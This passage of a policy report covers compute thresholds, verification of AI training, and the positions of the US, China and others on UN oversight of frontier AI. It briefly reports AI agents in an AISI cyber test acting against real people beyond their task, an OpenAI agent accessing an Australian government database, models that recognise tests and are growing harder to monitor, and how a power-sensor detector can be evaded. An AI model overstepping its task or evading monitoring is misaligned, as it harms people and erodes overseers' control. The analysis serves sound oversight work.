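| What people measure | Operations used in training | What the model can do in tests |
| Earliest useful warning | Before training, from the developer's plans | After the model has had enough training to test |
| Figures in current law | 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU, 10<sup>26</sup> in California | No test score in either law |
| Main failures | Efficient or copied models; extra compute during use | Missed abilities; models that recognise tests; inconsistent methods |

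The Call for Control mentions only capability thresholds, so under its wording states would meet after somebody had built a model that crossed one. A compute threshold would let them meet before training began.

Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute as the trigger for a pause because capability tests cannot find unknown dangers, but they would use test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. *Beyond Training* treats compute as a first filter. This seems right, because a regulator can use compute to decide which developers to look at, but compute is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

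### A worked example

The time needed for a training run is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined working speed. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If utilisation is 40 per cent, 100,000 such chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about eight years.

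| Chips | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

If a treaty's threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, inspectors would need to pay attention to a site with 10,000 chips but could mostly ignore an isolated site with 1,000, because its model would be obsolete long before it was finished. States might require sites to be declared if they have at least 5,000 chips. A site that size would take about 19 months to reach the threshold, which would leave a margin for faster chips and better utilisation.

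Outsiders can reliably find a data centre only if it has about 10,000 chips or more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A 1,000-chip site can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

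The number of sites would also be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, many of which do no AI work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already keeps about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards. Most governments would have little to declare, since more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to Camelli and de Mooij.

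Efficiency gains would gradually undo this. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After a little over three years, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10<sup>25</sup>, and a site with 1,000 chips could train it in under ten months. The run would be legal unless states lowered the treaty's threshold to match, and inspectors would then have to find sites that are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. At 100 chips, they would have to consider 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres, plus any hidden ones.

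Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but a treaty should still count all the chips an owner controls, not just those in one building. Otherwise, ten undeclared sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one declared site with 10,000. Cloud companies would also have to compare records, because a customer could rent a few chips from each.

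The figure of 10,000 chips applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state works to conceal them. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Methods of verification

The table combines readiness ratings from Ansari and Baker and colleagues with the likely cost to secrecy.

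| Method | What it detects | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or place | Near-term | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Data-centre declarations | Mismatches with the registry, power records or satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Location, size and power supply |
| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips, false declarations | Usable now | Layout and security; more if inspectors see models or code |
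| Sensors and network taps outside the chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Designs and laboratory tests | Patterns of use; taps can also capture sensitive data |
| On-chip mechanisms | The amount of computing, and perhaps its type | Needs years of research, then new chips | Potentially a great deal, unless the chip releases only a summary |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records, secret projects | Usable now | Whatever the person knows and is willing to tell |
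| National intelligence | Hidden sites and intentions | In use, but some states are much better at it | Potentially anything, without the target's consent |

**Chip registries.** A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. New chips are fairly easy to follow because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Chips already in use are harder to follow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace most of the rest with more work, but about a million chips might still be missing, ten times as many as in the 29-day example.

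A registry also needs a way to check that chips are where their owners say they are. A trusted server can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

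Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry, but they cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Under the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how hardware is being used, its operator must switch it off, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

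**Sensors.** A less drastic option is to measure a chip's behaviour from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this by clamping a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was running a model and standing idle, and flagged anything different. It had no examples of training to learn from, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

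However, the method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson mixed training into about 5 per cent of the data that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip, and did not test the method against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. The result is promising, but it does not show that the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

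**On-chip mechanisms.** The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure meter, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about four years later. If work began in 2027, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. Some designs would also let an outside authority slow down or disable chips. Many governments would refuse to give foreigners that power over their infrastructure, so a treaty would have a better chance if the chips only reported what they did.

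**Whistleblowers and interviews** need no new technology, and they work best against large projects that many people know about. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret site with 100 chips might need only a few trusted staff.

**Intelligence.** States can collect intelligence without permission, which makes it the main method for checking a country that keeps inspectors out. But a UN body has no spies, so most members would have to trust intelligence from a few powerful states. American claims in 2003 about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were wrong, so governments would have good reason to ask for evidence they could check themselves. An intelligence report is probably most useful as a reason to send inspectors.

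### How to check without taking secrets

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a few disks, so a company will not let a rival's government copy them. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say the ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

One proposal is to check samples of a training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training, and see whether they get the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals were misreported, checking 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). The repeated training would run on a cluster that both sides have examined and neither controls alone. This could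 show that a declared run was genuine, but it would not rule out a secret run elsewhere.

Inspectors could find undeclared work at a known site by recording the data traffic that enters and leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a device that would do this and keep evidence for later checks.

Middle powers could help check compliance, because the United States and China might each accept verification equipment in a third country more readily than in the other's territory. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues for Australia as a supplier of verification. Australia is an American ally, though, so China might prefer Singapore or Switzerland.

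Verification does not need to catch everything, because a treaty can be limited to activities that countries can detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) introduces its warnings about AI with a deadlock from early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer, the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An early AI treaty could likewise cover only very large training runs. But training runs, unlike underground tests, will probably get easier to hide every year.

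Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that verifying many kinds of agreement is likely feasible even very soon, given enough political will. But they add that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. If both of their claims are right, an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips, which are crude and intrusive.

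*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that technical work should begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Some of this work has started. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, examines what the two countries could and could not verify together.

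### What testing a model cannot show

Inspectors would also need to test models, because they could not determine whether a model is safe even if they knew everything about every chip. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt, better tools or another week of work might reveal an ability the test missed. A treaty that allowed a company to release any model that passed would therefore rely too heavily on the test.

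Testing is also becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI reported on 2 December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI tests models before release, so other governments' testers probably face the same problem with less access and experience.

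If testers find it harder to follow what a model is doing, they will be less certain whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Investigators may also find it harder to work out why an agent acted as it did after an accident, which would make their incident report less useful to other countries.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. An international testing centre would need the same protections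 from its first day, and access to specialists who can maintain them. These requirements are a strong argument for leaving the most dangerous tests to a few well-equipped institutes.

### The nuclear, aviation and telecommunications agencies

Politicians who want an international AI body usually point to the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The budgets below are approximate regular budgets for recent years and leave out most voluntary contributions.

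| | IAEA | ICAO | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | Inspects nuclear sites in states that accept safeguards; can report breaches to the Security Council | Sets aviation standards; audits governments' safety oversight | Runs binding radio regulations; issues voluntary technical standards |
| Yearly budget | Just over €400 million | 120 million Canadian dollars | 160 million Swiss francs |
| Time to set up | 3½ years, from an American proposal in 1953 to 1957 | About 2½ years, from the conference of 1944 to 1947 | 2½ months of talks in Paris in 1865 |
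| Where the likeness breaks | Nuclear material is physical; model weights can be copied | Aircraft have to land; a model can be used over the internet | States want compatible networks; an AI developer can gain by breaking a rule |

The IAEA is the closest precedent for checking limits on AI training. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are expensive, countable and made by few suppliers. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. The compute needed to train a dangerous model is also likely to change much more than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has.

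The IAEA's history also suggests that such a body takes longer than 3½ years to become effective. The agency began work in 1957, but states did not agree on a standard system of full safeguards until the early 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite regular inspections of its declared sites. States then agreed in 1997 on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though each country can decide whether to accept it. An AI agency that checked only declared data centres could similarly miss violations at undeclared ones.

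ICAO is a better model for starting quickly. Its council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a government that cannot follow one has to notify the others of the difference. Since 1999 it has regularly audited whether governments supervise aviation properly, but it does not inspect every airline. An AI body could similarly check whether, say, Canada's regulator has legal powers, trained staff and access to models. These audits would not require model weights or a new kind of chip. But they would not find a hidden data centre, and a good regulator in a country without frontier developers has little to supervise.

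The ITU is useful mainly as a model for technical standards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes verification as a way to confirm independently whether parties are meeting safety standards, but the ITU has no inspectors to do this. Its radio rules work partly because a country that ignores them risks interference with its own signals, whereas a company that secretly trains a better model faces no similar penalty.

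Governments could also begin without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the task force published its first 40 recommendations within a year. Its members review each other's laws and publicly list countries with serious weaknesses. Ansari discusses the task force as a model for supervising cloud companies, which can identify their customers and report unusually large orders for computing power, much as banks report suspicious payments. This model would work less well for companies such as Google and Meta, which own their data centres and do not need to rent chips.

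## Why does the United States oppose UN oversight of frontier AI?

International inspectors would do most of their work in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. President Donald Trump's administration rejects any such role for the UN. But it controls frontier AI at home, sometimes more forcefully than the Call for Control proposes, so its dispute with the middle powers is partly about who should control the technology.

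### From sponsor to opponent

Under President Joe Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council briefing on AI, which the United Nations called a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council. In the British statement to that meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, deputy ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its international leadership on AI governance.

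Trump returned to office a month later. The United States presented its new position to the Council in September 2025, a day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to an automatic UN transcript, he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress.

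In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the Scientific Panel and voted against them. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). At the New Delhi summit that month, Kratsios extended the objection beyond centralised control, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

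At France's Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Kratsios said that governments must not let their discussions of AI "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. His wording does not rule out dialogue.

The American position has changed a lot in tone since 2024 but less in substance. The American resolution only asked states to encourage testing and incident reporting, and Biden's government did not propose letting a UN body inspect American developers. A future president might lead UN discussions again and still refuse oversight.

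### National sovereignty

The US representative began the February objection "With sovereignty in mind". Americans can vote out the people who make their laws, but the United States has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, and almost none of the other members host a frontier developer. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments that it was not in their people's interest to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

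There is little evidence that the existing UN bodies threaten American sovereignty, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can give orders to an American company. The worry about sovereignty makes more sense as a prediction about future bodies, because the Call for Control asks states to explore a new institution.

Spain replied after the February vote that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The incidents of 2026 support this. In one, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database. This threatened Australia's control over its own systems, yet Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the agent.

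A treaty would also bind the United States only if it chose to join. It accepted international inspections of American chemical plants on these terms when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The choice Kratsios presents between symbolism and sacrifice leaves out measures such as shared incident reports, which would be useful without taking any decision away from Congress.

### Competition with China

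The United States told the Assembly in February that technologies such as AI "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". An agreement that set the same limits on the United States and China could still favour China in that competition. A secret American project would risk exposure by whistleblowers, journalists and Congress, while a Chinese one might stay hidden. Because verification is still immature, the United States could give up its lead without knowing whether China had complied.

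American officials mostly offer evidence that the United States is ahead in AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, "We're leading now over China by a lot" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). In New Delhi, Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

A big lead is also a reason for caution, because the leading country can test each model for a few weeks before release and still stay ahead. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the Security Council in 2025 that the only wise choice was to compete for national interest while cooperating for everyone's benefit. In the same debate, Pakistan's defence minister said that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail.

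Neither reply includes a way for the United States to check whether China is complying. The argument from competition is therefore strong against a cap on training, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against shared tests and incident reports, because a country loses little by reporting honestly even if its rival doesn't.

### Distrust of the UN

Trump told the Assembly that the UN must stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". In February, the US mission had called for the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" of international peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the mission, also objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel (Newsday, 2026). Kratsios complained that the Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

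Guterres said he had picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so they could not reject individual members. Like the United States, Ukraine had doubts about the selection. It abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

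Other governments thought these problems could be fixed. The Group of 77 (2026) said it had always wanted a transparent and merit-based selection, and it welcomed the list. Britain voted for the members but urged them to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. If the complaint is about transparency, adopting and publishing such procedures is a better remedy than rejecting the Panel.

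Another problem with the "core missions" argument is that the United States lists peace and security among those missions, and France brought frontier AI to the Security Council on that ground.

### Censorship and surveillance

Lovelace said in February that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. She warned that authoritarian governments wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies". The main evidence comes from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the plan says that international efforts have produced "vague 'codes of conduct'" and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

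Kratsios goes further and argues that regulation in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely, because it centralises control. This could happen if an office with the power to decide who may train a model also began to decide what the model may output.

The worry about censorship is reasonable. Authoritarian governments have the same vote in the General Assembly as any other member, and the Call for Control's first signatories included Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. A treaty duty to prevent "harmful" content would make it much easier for such governments to justify censorship.

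Middle powers can answer this objection by keeping an agreement narrow. Testers can check whether a model helps people make a pathogen, or whether an agent breaks out of its test environment, without judging anyone's opinions. The 2024 American resolution called for an end to AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law, and a treaty could include similar wording. American negotiators would be in a good position to insist on both limits. If they stay away, China will have more influence over the text.

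### Do rules slow beneficial uses?

Kratsios's main historical example is nuclear power, which he called a promising technology that people "abandoned and left unrealized" out of fear. He says a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, cites Europe as a current example. According to Nextgov, he said in April that EU regulation was driving American companies away and that Europe's technological lag "will not be reversible in years".

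Both examples are weaker than they sound. Strict rules did make nuclear plants more expensive, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned many people against them. A serious AI accident could have the same effect. Europe was behind in AI well before the AI Act took effect, partly because it had less venture capital. The point about established companies is stronger, since a start-up would find it harder than Google to pay for months of independent evaluation. A treaty could deal with this by applying only to the most capable models.

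Some of Kratsios's argument supports the case for oversight. He names a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and says that policies to protect the public are necessary to earn that trust. But he wants national legislators to write the rules, for particular uses and industries. The EU replies in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) that countries need to cooperate to avoid a race to the bottom in which they pursue technological advances "at any cost".

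Developing countries have generally not asked the United States to protect them from international rules on AI. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China in February, Uruguay recalled the group's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. In 2025, Panama's foreign minister asked the Security Council for an international regulatory framework and independent audits. Many of these governments want access to AI most of all, but they do not seem to think that rules would prevent it. Tests before release would affect a handful of developers and make little difference to, for example, a clinic in Kenya using last year's model.

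### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

After Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media. He wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). In the same post, he said his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name.

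Trump took a similar position at the General Assembly on 22 September. He called international oversight a "globalist scheme", compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth". But he said that American law enforcement agencies would rein in the sector if needed. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules. Gold contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

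According to an October report in the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a task force on 4 October called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

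Within about ten weeks, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting that some of it needed managing. This matters for diplomacy because a government that denies a risk has little reason to discuss it with anyone. But Trump did not offer the UN a role in either November remark. It is also hard to tell which guardrails he would consider too robust, though his administration's actions at home are a better guide than his remarks.

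### Control at home

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine AI models before release. Nextgov describes the scheme as voluntary and says officials would look for cybersecurity and national security risks. The order provides for access up to 30 days before release and says it creates no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

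The government also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Roytburg adds that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step, and that the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

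The Call for Control would not require a company to hold back a model that performed poorly in tests, but the US government has forced a company to withdraw two models that were already available. Bengio proposed licensing to the Security Council in September, but according to Lawfare, the United States already had something close to a licensing system.

A defender of the administration could say that it can consistently oversee AI companies itself and oppose UN oversight, because such decisions belong to an elected government that has its own intelligence agencies and answers to American courts. The sovereignty argument therefore still holds. The claim that safety warnings are a hoax is much harder to defend, because a government that believed it would have little need to inspect models before release. The administration also has a harder time arguing that outside control of AI companies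 stifles progress when it exercises so much of that control itself.

The dispute is partly about who controls frontier AI. Both sides want someone outside the company to examine a model early, but they disagree about who should do it and who should learn the results. In November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). If American officials find a weakness in a model used by Norwegian hospitals, Norway has no right to be told.

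The two sides also disagree about which risks to address. The June order is about cybersecurity and national security, while the middle powers also want protection against loss of control, so a model that satisfies American officials could still worry Norwegian ones.

The June episode also weakens the American alternative to global governance. In New Delhi, Kratsios promised other countries "sovereign AI" built with American technology. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies and the infrastructure they sell. But a decision in Washington made Anthropic's best models unavailable for 19 days, which shows that a foreign government can lose access to the model it planned to run even if it owns the data centre.

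### What Washington has accepted or left open

American officials have never ruled out all cooperation. They prefer arrangements that let them choose their partners or that leave decisions to national governments and companies.

| Form of cooperation | American position | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks on cybersecurity | Joined the consensus on a 2025 resolution | No "exorbitant" new costs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Sent a working-level delegation to Geneva in July 2026 | No drift towards global governance |
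| Coordination on cyber threats, physical infrastructure and deepfakes | Under discussion in June 2026 | Helberg said the administration had not decided |
| Talks on AI incidents with China | A narrow understanding | Gives other countries no part in it |
| Standards for AI agents | A US initiative announced in February 2026 | Industry leads the work |
| Help for developing countries | Finance, and technical volunteers through a new Tech Prosperity Corps | Tied to imports of American AI |

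The cybersecurity talks may be the most useful opening at the UN. The United States recognised the "significance" of the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum, open to all member states, on the security of information and communications technology, in its *Explanation of vote*. Russia told the Security Council in 2025 that discussions of cyberattacks involving AI belonged there, so at least two countries with a veto accept the forum.

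An AI agent breaking into a company's systems is a cybersecurity problem regardless of one's views on existential risk, and it fits Helberg's description of "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". Middle powers could therefore propose common categories for such break-ins, and a way to warn victims, without asking the United States to accept a new institution. The forum would be poorly suited to discussing biological risks or limits on training, and the United States could still object to the cost of anything that needed permanent staff.

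## Where do China, Russia, India and other states stand?

China's diplomats want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, which is almost the opposite of the American position. But China has not offered to limit what its own companies train, and its most practical agreement on AI incidents is with the United States alone. Russia wants each state to set its own controls. India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Britain were not on the Call for Control's launch list either, though most of them have backed similar ideas elsewhere.

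### What China asks for

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a policy statement from October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for a testing system based on levels of risk. It also supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. This is very close to the Call for Control's request that states "explore" an institution, so China could have signed that part of the call without changing its policy.

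Chinese officials have maintained this position. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as "a significant step forward" (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). In April 2026, China's ambassador in Vienna again called the UN the main channel for AI governance, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026).

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, set out China's position more fully at France's Security Council meeting on 23 September, making requests much like those Norway or France could have made. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he asked states to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. He also wanted an early agreement on a global governance framework with broad support.

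The rest of Fu's speech was about access. He said every state has the right to choose its own AI technology and suppliers. In his view, exclusive "small circles" and pressure to take sides hold back smaller countries and split technical standards, which creates security risks. He told the Council on 24 November that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He had already objected to "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" in December 2024, as China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports.

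Fu did not name the American export controls on advanced chips, but diplomats would have recognised the reference. His point about standards is partly right, because a safety test is less useful if half the world's systems do not support it. But "technological barriers" could also describe measures that a safety agreement might need, such as a ban on selling chips to a country that refuses inspections. China could therefore support the aims of an agreement but oppose the means of enforcing it.

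Fu also encouraged open-source AI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish models for anyone to download, so an international rule against releasing dangerous models in this way would affect them more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that it had 29 signatory countries, mostly low- or middle-income. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in Shanghai on 17 July, so the 29 probably include China. Fu told the Security Council that the organisation was the first intergovernmental one for AI and that other countries were welcome to join.

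Mills reports that the organisation emphasises development and technology transfer. Fu called it an "open platform" and did not mention any power to inspect data centres, require tests or collect incident reports. Nothing in either account suggests that China's membership would require a Chinese developer to change how it trains a model.

It is also not a UN body. Its members founded it by signing up in Shanghai, so the General Assembly does not control its budget or work. Such an organisation can become a UN specialised agency through an agreement with the UN, as UNESCO did, but Fu presented this one only as a Chinese contribution to AI governance.

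China's decision to start a separate organisation in Shanghai is in tension with its support for the UN as the main channel. The best defence of the decision is that the UN has been slow to deliver what developing countries want. According to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, cited by Mills, researchers and developers in Africa's 54 countries have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processors. China could supply many more before the UN's proposed Global Fund receives any money.

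Countries that depend on Chinese processors and engineers might become reluctant to vote for inspections that China opposes, and countries that depend on American suppliers could feel the same pressure from Washington. The Assembly has not yet voted on inspections, so neither prediction has been tested.

### Has China accepted limits on its own developers?

China restricts what its companies release at home. Under rules from 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules are mostly about content. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered an internal test like the one that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

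On 14 September 2026 the Chinese authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It updates the classification of risks and recommends technical and other safeguards, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Government-backed recommendations can strongly influence Chinese companies, but they do not set a limit that another country could check.

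China endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Paris summit text in February 2025. It attended the Seoul summit but did not join the 27 nations that agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China has also accepted limits on the military use of AI. It first agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear launches. In November 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

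None of these commitments caps training, requires tests before developers use a model internally, or lets foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre. China has therefore accepted some limits on how people use AI, but none on frontier development.

China might gain from a high cap, which would probably restrict American companies first because the United States has far more AI computing power. However, a low cap would make it much harder for Chinese companies to catch up. Inspectors would also see how many advanced chips China has obtained despite American export controls.

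Zhang reported on the day of the French meeting that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were expected to brief the Council, where they would have had to discuss their safety work in public. Neither was among the invited speakers whom Shang and Tan later listed, so the Council questioned American companies about their accidents but heard from no Chinese developer.

### The US–China understanding on AI incidents

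Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis published by Fudan University notes that the two countries' trade negotiators handled most of the preparations. It describes this as practical, because those teams already met often, and as a sign that the talks would lean towards export controls and other trade questions.

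The negotiators met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The visit began on 23 September, the same day that American and Chinese officials gave the Security Council opposing views on global governance. It ended two days later with an agreement on two things:

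- a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents

The public record of the agreement is a few sentences from each government. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both versions, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two sides had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese version still uses "AI".

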